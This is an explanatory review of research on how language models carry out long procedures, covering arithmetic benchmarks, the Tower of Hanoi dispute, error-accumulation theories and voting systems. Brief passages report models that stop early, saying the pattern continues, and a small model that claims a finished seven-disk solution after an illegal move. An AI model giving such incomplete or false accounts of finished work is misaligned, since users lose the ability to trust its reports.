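| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 | 17 of 21 |
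| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 | 48 of 52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 | 18 of 64 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 | 63 of 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 | 68 of 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 | 93 of 99 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A 20-digit product has an arithmetic load of about 1,450, four times the load at which Gemini 3.1 Pro began to make mistakes.

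Long sums gave the models more trouble than long products, partly because of the token budget. The budget allows about 33 tokens per column for a 1,000-digit sum, including the final answer, compared with about 82 for each of the 400 single-digit products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers. Every model except Gemma 4 31B had between three and six failures that were not due to running out of tokens. These similar counts don't show that the weaker models calculate as reliably as the best ones, because the weaker models might have made more mistakes if they had had enough tokens to finish.

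These results look much better than those of Bie and colleagues, but the models are newer and had plenty of room to write out steps, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer. No model appears in both studies, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The studies also used different numbers of problems, and a score of 20 out of 20 at one length is compatible with a true error rate of almost 14 percent.

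Other experiments suggest that written steps help only if the model can use them well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the final version, trained with reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate with written steps than without, by 6.2 percentage points. That figure excludes replies that did not finish within 2,048 tokens, and the final version often failed to finish six-digit sums. The two earlier versions did better when given the final version's steps than with their own, so reinforcement learning seems to have improved the steps that the model writes more than its ability to use them.

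Chain of thought can make very small models less accurate. Mohsenvand found that Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without chain of thought and 3 with it. In all 217 failures with chain of thought, the model ran out of tokens.

### Mistakes that look like answers

All seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers, well within the token budget, so they weren't obvious failures like a reply that runs out of tokens. They differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. A single dropped or repeated digit could cause hundreds of wrong digits by shifting everything after it, though Mohsenvand doesn't classify the errors. In a longer task, such as a financial calculation, a model or program would carry the wrong number into the next step.

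Rough checks often miss mistakes like these. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a wrong answer, it was off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. This pattern was weaker in two related models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Bolton and colleagues also found that the close-carry explanation doesn't transfer neatly to multiplication, because mistakes there did not cluster around close carries.

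Casting out nines, a traditional arithmetic check, can miss one of the two main errors in addition. It compares remainders after division by 9, which you can find by adding up the digits. In the example above, 52,814,671 and 31,267,545 leave remainders of 7 and 6, so their sum should leave 13 − 9 = 4. The correct answer leaves 4, while the answer with the dropped carry leaves 3, so the check catches that error. But the misaligned answer, 559,414,255, also passes, because shifting a number one place multiplies it by 10, which doesn't change its remainder. The extra digit in the answer would still reveal the error.

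### What a near-perfect score shows

The products are good evidence against simple recall. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of them, and similarity to known products isn't enough to determine all 40 or so digits of a new one. The three leading models must have carried out some procedure that works on typical numbers of this size. The schoolbook method would take 15,620 single-digit multiplications to compute the 120 products, and these models made no errors in the final answers. If errors were independent, that would suggest an error rate below about one in 5,000 single-digit multiplications. The pattern-matching account of Dziri and colleagues may have been right about the models of 2023, but it doesn't explain these results.

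*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke to examine whether the procedure is exact. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers can rule out every alternative of this kind.

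Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to language models, so it can't show that models in particular lack the rule. It also concerns what could justify any claim to be following a rule, which engineers usually don't need to know. But the practical version of the problem is real. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state procedure that, much like quus, gives correct answers for short binary sums and wrong answers for longer ones.

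Barman and colleagues argue that a model with the rule should keep working on larger numbers, or get worse gradually because of limits such as memory, whereas a model without it should collapse. By that standard, GPT-6.1 Sol does well, with 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits and 19 at 1,000. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 18 to 9, but eight of its eleven failures at 1,000 digits came from running out of tokens, so the drop alone doesn't show the collapse expected of a model without the rule.

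Random numbers also leave some of the hardest cases untested, such as the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed. The 100 sums in Mohsenvand's comparison have 28,800 columns in total, but there is only about a 3 percent chance that any of them contains six columns in a row whose digits sum to 9, so the test provides almost no evidence about long carries. A better test would include numbers made mostly of 9s or 0s, pairs of unequal length, and lengths just above and below a multiple of three. It would also repeat each failed problem several times to distinguish random errors from a faulty rule.

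## Giving reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi

Unlike a long sum, where every column brings new digits, the Tower of Hanoi has only one input, the number of disks, and a short rule determines every move. Many textbooks and websites explain the method, so most language models have probably seen it in training. This makes the puzzle a good test of whether a model can keep carrying out a procedure it already knows. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could not do this, which started a long public argument.

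### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle starts with *N* disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and ends when the whole stack is on the third. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it can't go on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive. To move *N* disks to the third peg, the solver moves the top *N* − 1 to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the other *N* − 1 on top of it. Moving *N* − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the method repeats until only one disk is left. If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves, then *M*(1) = 1 and *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, so *M*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on one peg.

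Three disks take seven moves. Disk 1 is the smallest, and the last three columns list the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk | From | To | First peg | Middle peg | Third peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | first | third | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | first | middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | third | middle | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4 | 3 | first | third | – | 2 1 | 3 |
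| 5 | 1 | middle | first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | middle | third | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | first | third | – | – | 3 2 1 |

The table also shows a simpler way to find the moves. Disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered turn, the move is the only legal one that leaves disk 1 in place. Someone who follows this rule doesn't need to plan ahead, but does need to know where the disks are.

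### What Apple's researchers found

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and o3-mini (January 2025). For comparison, they also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, without tools, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

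| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where these models' accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg | 2^*N* − 1 | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one gap | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their agents across in a small boat | grows roughly in line with *N* | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
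| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks between stacks | grows roughly in line with *N* | about 30 blocks |

On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

The number of moves doesn't explain the differences between puzzles, since the models could often make a hundred correct moves in Hanoi but failed at River Crossing after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of large River Crossing puzzles. River Crossing may also be harder because it requires search, whereas Hanoi doesn't once the rule is known.

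Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk puzzle but, according to Marcus, fewer than 80 percent with seven disks and almost none with eight. An eighth disk raises the number of moves from 127 to 255. If every move had the same independent chance of error, this would roughly square the success rate, so a model that solved 60 percent of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 36 percent with eight. The chance of error per move must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle, or errors must have come in clusters. *A model of errors in transformers* reports a similar collapse in a ten-disk version with randomly relabelled disks, and attributes it to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

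The models used more reasoning tokens as the number of disks grew, then fewer near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most runs were far below the token limit. The drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

First errors sometimes came earlier in larger puzzles. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it sometimes failed before move 50. This is odd because the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the model was failing at moves it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle. However, early errors can also occur by chance. A model with a constant 1 percent chance of error per move would make its first error within 50 moves in about 40 percent of runs, so only averages over many runs can show that the larger puzzle was harder from the start.

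Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected a clear improvement, because finding a solution should take more work than following one.

Critics replied that the models already knew the famous Hanoi algorithm, so supplying it told them nothing new. The revised paper reports the same experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again finds no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping searches by trying moves and backing up from dead ends. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so this experiment is a poor test of whether models can follow a known sequence of steps. The Hanoi result is more informative, and the simplest explanation for it is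 that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out.

### The reply that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the failures came from the design of the tests. Alex Lawsen, who worked for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the main mistake in River Crossing. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The first version listed the model as lead author, and an RCR Wireless article, *Anthropic fires back*, at first presented the paper as a response from Anthropic.

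Lawsen then explained that the rebuttal was a joke. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen describing it as intended satire that turned out to be indistinguishable from much of what researchers submit to conferences. The Decoder reports that Lawsen never meant it seriously and said it was full of errors. Marcus concludes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's findings still stand.

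Lawsen's position is less clear than the word "joke" suggests. In a corrected version of the paper, Lawsen admits a mistake in the token count and drops one of the original assumptions, but keeps the main conclusion that the failures reflect limits on answer length. Lawsen also calls the paper's experiments preliminary. The paper's origins are a reason to check its claims carefully, but they don't make the claims wrong, and Apple's researchers changed their own paper in response to two of its criticisms.

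### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write in Apple's format, so a complete answer needs roughly 10 × (2^*N* − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could list the shortest solution for 13 disks within the 64,000-token limit, even if it could work out every move. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 from the revised paper. Even the 12-disk solution might not fit, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the final answer, and two copies would take about 82,000 tokens.

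None of this explains the collapse at eight disks, where a complete list takes up only 4 percent of the limit. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the end of the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked models for complete solutions with up to eight disks, and none of the replies was cut off.

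The first version of Lawsen's paper avoided this problem by assuming that models had to write out the entire list again at every step. That would have limited them to six or seven disks, close to where the collapse was observed. Readers objected that the models didn't work that way, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

The argument in the corrected version is instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to keep the answer short. Early stopping could explain some unfinished lists and some of the fall in token use, but not an illegal move a fifth of the way through an eight-disk solution. Research on early stopping continues in *Lost in Context* (2026), which uses the same puzzle to look for signs of what it calls context anxiety in models working with long texts.

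A more direct test is to ask for only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) this way in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, with ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Each request gave the model the current position of the disks and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so running out of room for the answer can't have been the only cause.

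Having two copies of the model take turns worked even less well, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Most positions have three legal moves, and only one makes progress, so following the rules isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because splitting the answer into short requests leaves the total number of moves unchanged. A model with a small chance of error on each move would still probably fail at some point.

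### Did random sampling cause the errors?

A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring more likely ones, so a few unlucky picks could spoil a long answer.

To test this explanation, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it had solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles, only four or five of about 25 samples, and collapsed at nine disks, so randomness had helped slightly, if at all.

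Temperature zero removes the random choice between tokens, but the model can still rank a wrong token first. The test therefore rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause of the collapse, though small errors in the model's calculations could still build up and cause it.

### The boat that was too small

In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds *k* people, the puzzle has a solution when *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. Apple's original tests included six or more pairs with a boat for three, and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

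Lawsen was right about this, the clearest error in the original paper. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their findings don't depend on the impossible cases, because most of the models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) did much better. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across. With four-person boats, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The early failures in River Crossing were therefore specific to the models Apple tested, not a general limit of reasoning models in 2025.

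The result with 100 pairs is weak evidence of planning ability, because a boat for four allows a solution that needs no search. Two pairs cross together, then one pair brings the boat back and collects the next pair, repeating until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their agent, so the constraint is always satisfied. The result is still useful as a test of execution, because it shows that a model could list all 197 crossings of this simple routine without a mistake. Hanoi with eight disks isn't much longer, but its position changes in a more complicated way.

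### Writing the program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 (March 2025), OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The solution has 32,767 moves, more than a hundred times as many as the solution to the eight-disk puzzle, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved by listing the moves.

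Lawsen concludes that the models understand the solution and that Apple's test measured typing rather than reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may be able to write one without understanding the solution. They compare a model using tools to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher wants to know whether the student can do the work.

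Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about different abilities. A correct program is good evidence that a model can state the algorithm, possibly from memory, but it is no evidence that the model can carry out all 32,767 moves, because the computer running the program does that. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model separately from its tools. As with arithmetic, the answer depends on whether the aim is to solve the puzzle or to measure what the network itself can do.

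Some critics also objected that many people would fail with eight disks. Marcus accepts this as a weakness in the argument, but replies that people invented computers because they make such mistakes, and that machines should do better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument depended on the models failing even when given the algorithm, not on a comparison with people. That reply is fair for exact execution, where the algorithm itself is the standard. It gives weaker support to the broader claim that the models don't reason, since a person can understand the method and still lose track of the disks.

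### Results from newer models

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from models released in the first half of 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models in April 2026 on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had at least five levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer.

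All six models solved the first two levels of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. At the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) and DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) still succeeded. The other four collapsed:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)
- Qwen Plus (July 2025)
- GPT-5 Pro (August 2025)
- Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025)

GPT-5 Pro had the best overall record, with about 80 percent of all puzzles solved, so general strength didn't guarantee success at Hanoi.

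These results are hard to compare with Apple's because Utsho and colleagues report levels rather than numbers of disks. They also use "collapse" for any reply that doesn't contain a complete, readable solution within the token budget, so the term covers both wrong reasoning and answers that were too long or badly formatted. This brings back the output-length problem that Apple's revision had largely fixed.

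Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden drop in accuracy is a sign of heuristics, whereas real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But accuracy on Hanoi can drop suddenly even when a model follows the algorithm, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the algorithm perfectly except for a 0.5 percent chance of error per move would solve 73 percent of six-disk puzzles, 28 percent with eight disks and less than 1 percent with ten. A fairer test would compare accuracy with the number of moves and check whether the error rate per move stays the same.

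Some of their other scores also depend on how they set the task. Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion possible positions, yet all six models solved its first three levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. The prompt lists the turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by undoing them in reverse order.

Wrong answers can still look like finished solutions. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B (April 2025), a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried an illegal move with disk 5 when it was disk 1's turn. It wrote about 40 more moves and stated at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. Solving the puzzle with seven disks takes at least 127 moves; 63 is the minimum for six.

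*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested even newer models on games in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) and Claude 4.5 (late 2025) both scored about 74 percent, and GPT-5.4 (early 2026) scored 49 percent. These scores are averages over many games that reward finding a good strategy, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can follow a known strategy exactly.

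None of these studies includes the leading models of autumn 2026. The closest evidence is from long addition, where GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums of 1,000 digits right without tools, as described above. A ten-disk puzzle takes a similar number of steps, so the best models probably no longer collapse at eight disks. But each step in Hanoi requires keeping track of several disks' positions rather than a single carry, so success at addition doesn't prove that a model can solve the puzzle in a single call. The million-move solution by Meyerson and colleagues doesn't prove it either, because their system divided the work among many separate calls to a model.

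### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The dispute showed that knowing a procedure, writing it as code and carrying it out step by step are separate abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example. It could write a program for 15 disks but couldn't reliably list the moves for eight, even with the algorithm in the prompt. Whether language models reason remained unsettled, partly because the two sides meant different things by "reason".

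A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others. To find out whether a model knows the method, a tester can ask for the next move from many positions. To test whether it can write the method as code, the tester can run its program on puzzles of several sizes, preferably with changed rules so that a memorised program won't work. Testing execution requires a full run without tools, with enough tokens to finish and a check on every move.

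It also helps to have the model write down the position of the disks after each move, which Apple's answer format didn't require. *LEAD* (2026) does this for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and supplies the best strategy in the prompt. The record shows whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then lost track of the disks, two errors that look the same in a list of moves.

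## Why long runs go wrong, and repair by splitting and voting

A model that knows a procedure can still fail to carry it out. Small inaccuracies can build up inside the network, mistakes already in the text can make new ones more likely, and the model can skip steps or stop early. The right repair depends on the cause. Researchers have completed a run of more than a million steps by giving each step to a separate call and voting on the result, but voting corrects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

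### Noise that builds up

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that each step fails independently of the others. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose instead that a single disturbance grows with the length of the task.

Each step of long addition needs only two digits and a carry, so attention should ignore all the other digits. In practice it gives each of them a little weight, which adds small errors to the model's internal result, and a longer sum has more of these digits. When the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, the errors tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The model writes the token closest to its internal result, so the total error produces a wrong token only once it crosses a threshold.

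Raju and Netrapalli assume that the disturbance has *q* independent components, each following a normal distribution. The probability *a* that the whole answer is correct is then:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*x*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*, and Γ(*x*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter *q* is the number of directions an error could take, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The parameter *r* measures the noise, with the average squared size of the disturbance at length *c* equal to *rc*² times the square of the threshold.

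With *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). If *r* = 0.0001, then 1/(*rc*²) is 4 at length 50, and the accuracy is 1 − *e*⁻⁴, or about 98 percent. The table compares this curve with the curve for independent errors, which uses a per-step accuracy that makes the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
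| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect on short tasks, then drops sharply around the length where the average disturbance reaches the threshold. A model can therefore seem to collapse from one puzzle size to the next even though its noise level, *r*, hasn't changed. On very long tasks, accuracy falls roughly as *c*^(−*q*), so with *q* = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by four. Independent errors eventually reduce accuracy more, because doubling the length squares it.

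### Testing the curve

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning switched on. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers
- choosing items from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours
- listing Tower of Hanoi moves
- adding decimal numbers
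- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers

The Tower of Hanoi task was to give the first *c* moves with ten disks. The disks were labelled in random order, so that a memorised solution would be wrong, and the model was given a rule that needs no planning. It writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the last 1 in third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed, and it followed the formula. On the fitted curves, it falls to 50 percent at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. The same formula fits list reversal, which involves hardly any reasoning.

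The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy fit the formula's curve. The formula also overestimated how well Flash would reverse short lists.

These fits are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. Raju and Netrapalli chose *r* and *q* separately for each model and task, and they studied only the models' answers, not their attention. If the stray contributions partly cancelled, the disturbance would grow with the square root of the length, and a formula that assumes this fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the version above because it gives more plausible values of *q*. Even so, the best value of *q*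 for Pro's addition by the fixed procedure is 0.56, which can't be a number of directions. The close-carry errors described earlier fit the independent formula well, so one curve may not cover all arithmetic.

A further experiment supports the idea of misdirected attention more directly. If models attend to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3*x* + 4 and every digit is labelled with its place. On the fitted curves for multiplication, this raises the length at which Flash is right half the time from about 8 digits to 17. For Pro, the stronger model, that length is about 12 without the labels. But the prompt also prescribed a different method of multiplying, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

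### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found another reason accuracy falls as a run goes on. In their running-total task, the model sees its own earlier answers, some of which may be wrong. To separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of a longer text, they replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong.

With a perfect history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the lower their accuracy at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes includes more mistakes. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was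 already wrong, so the drop isn't just one early error carried forward.

Larger models were just as vulnerable, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without writing out its work, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100.

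A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one counter value in the model's history, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, correctly adding 1 at each step, so the counter stayed wrong.

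A reminder of the true count before each later record corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. In a separate test with irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. But the reminders came from a program that already had the correct count. In a real task, something outside the model would have to keep that count.

### Skipped steps and missing answers

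Some failures have little to do with miscalculation. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models short programs in plain language. Each program started with two numbers and built a list of results, for example by adding result 1 to result 2, then subtracting result 2 from result 3. Across 55,000 problems, the average share of first answers that were correct fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95.

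Models often wrote out fewer steps than the program contained. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies with the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. The share of replies with no readable answer also rose by about 25 points on average. After a wrong first answer, models almost never went on to give the right one.

Accuracy fell by about 24 points when a program step could use any of the last seven results instead of only the most recent. We would expect this drop if misdirected attention causes the errors, because the model has to pick the right value from several similar ones.

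We can't tell from the averages which theory of error is right, however. With a constant accuracy per step, 63 percent over 5 steps would mean about 91 percent per step and less than 0.02 percent over 95 steps, far below the observed 20 percent. This is probably because the averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations. Models did about 35 points better on programs of additions or subtractions than on multiplications or divisions, partly because repeated multiplication produced enormous numbers. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

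### From single steps to whole runs

Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, tested single steps and whole runs on the same problems. He trained two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to carry out six graph algorithms on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. At each step, the model read the graph and the current state and wrote one action, such as which link to add. Ordinary code then applied the action to produce the next state.

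To measure step accuracy, Podstawski always gave the model a correct state. In a whole run, the model continued from the state its own earlier actions had produced. The table shows Llama's results on 150 new graphs. The last column is the step accuracy raised to the power of about 25, the average number of steps.

| Algorithm | Steps correct | Whole runs correct | Prediction if errors were independent |
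|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Graph colouring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 73% |
| Prim (cheapest network linking all nodes) | 93.9% | 41.3% | 21% |
| Borůvka (the same problem by another method) | 92.7% | 21.3% | 16% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 83.5% | 13.3% | 1% |

With a step accuracy of 93 percent, about four in five runs of Borůvka's algorithm were wrong. Most whole-run scores are still higher than they would be if errors were independent. Some graphs were probably much harder than others, so errors clustered in fewer runs. Qwen2.5 is an extreme case. It got 97.0 percent of steps right in breadth-first search. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 46 percent of runs right, but it got 95.3 percent right because a few graphs accounted for most of its errors. For Prim's and Borůvka's algorithms,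 a run could also reach the right network by a different sequence of steps.

The comparison gives no sign that the models' own mistakes made their later steps worse overall. This fits Podstawski's setup, in which the model saw only the current state and not its earlier answers. Before this training, neither model completed any run correctly.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Whether voting can repair a run depends on what happens when the model tries the same step again. Hägele and colleagues divide error into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

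error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts.

Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of error on every attempt at every step. Another always gets nine steps in ten right and always gives the same wrong answer on the tenth. Both get 90 percent of steps right on average. Voting would remove nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the second's, because the second model would give the same wrong answer in every vote.

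Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance makes up a larger share of the error as reasoning gets longer is therefore encouraging for voting. But the finding is an average over many problems, and a single strongly biased step can make a long run fail. Raju and Netrapalli's formula doesn't predict whether a second attempt at the same input would go wrong in the same way, because their noise varies from one input to another.

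Voting may also help less than using a better model. Sinha and colleagues found that combining several parallel answers did not match the gain from a larger model.

### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It uses gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning.

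Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and the simple strategy described earlier, in which disk 1 moves every other turn and only one move is possible in between. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the run, so a long history can't interfere with the reply and the model has no earlier replies to copy.

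The system asks the same question several times and counts identical replies as votes for the same answer. It stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently correct with probability *p*. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer *k* ahead contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that puts the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every such sequence, so the probability that the wrong answer wins is:

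(1 − *p*)^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a million times, which still leaves only a 34 percent chance of completing a million steps. Small changes in either number have a large effect:

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect run, *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run, *p* = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | almost zero | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.2% |
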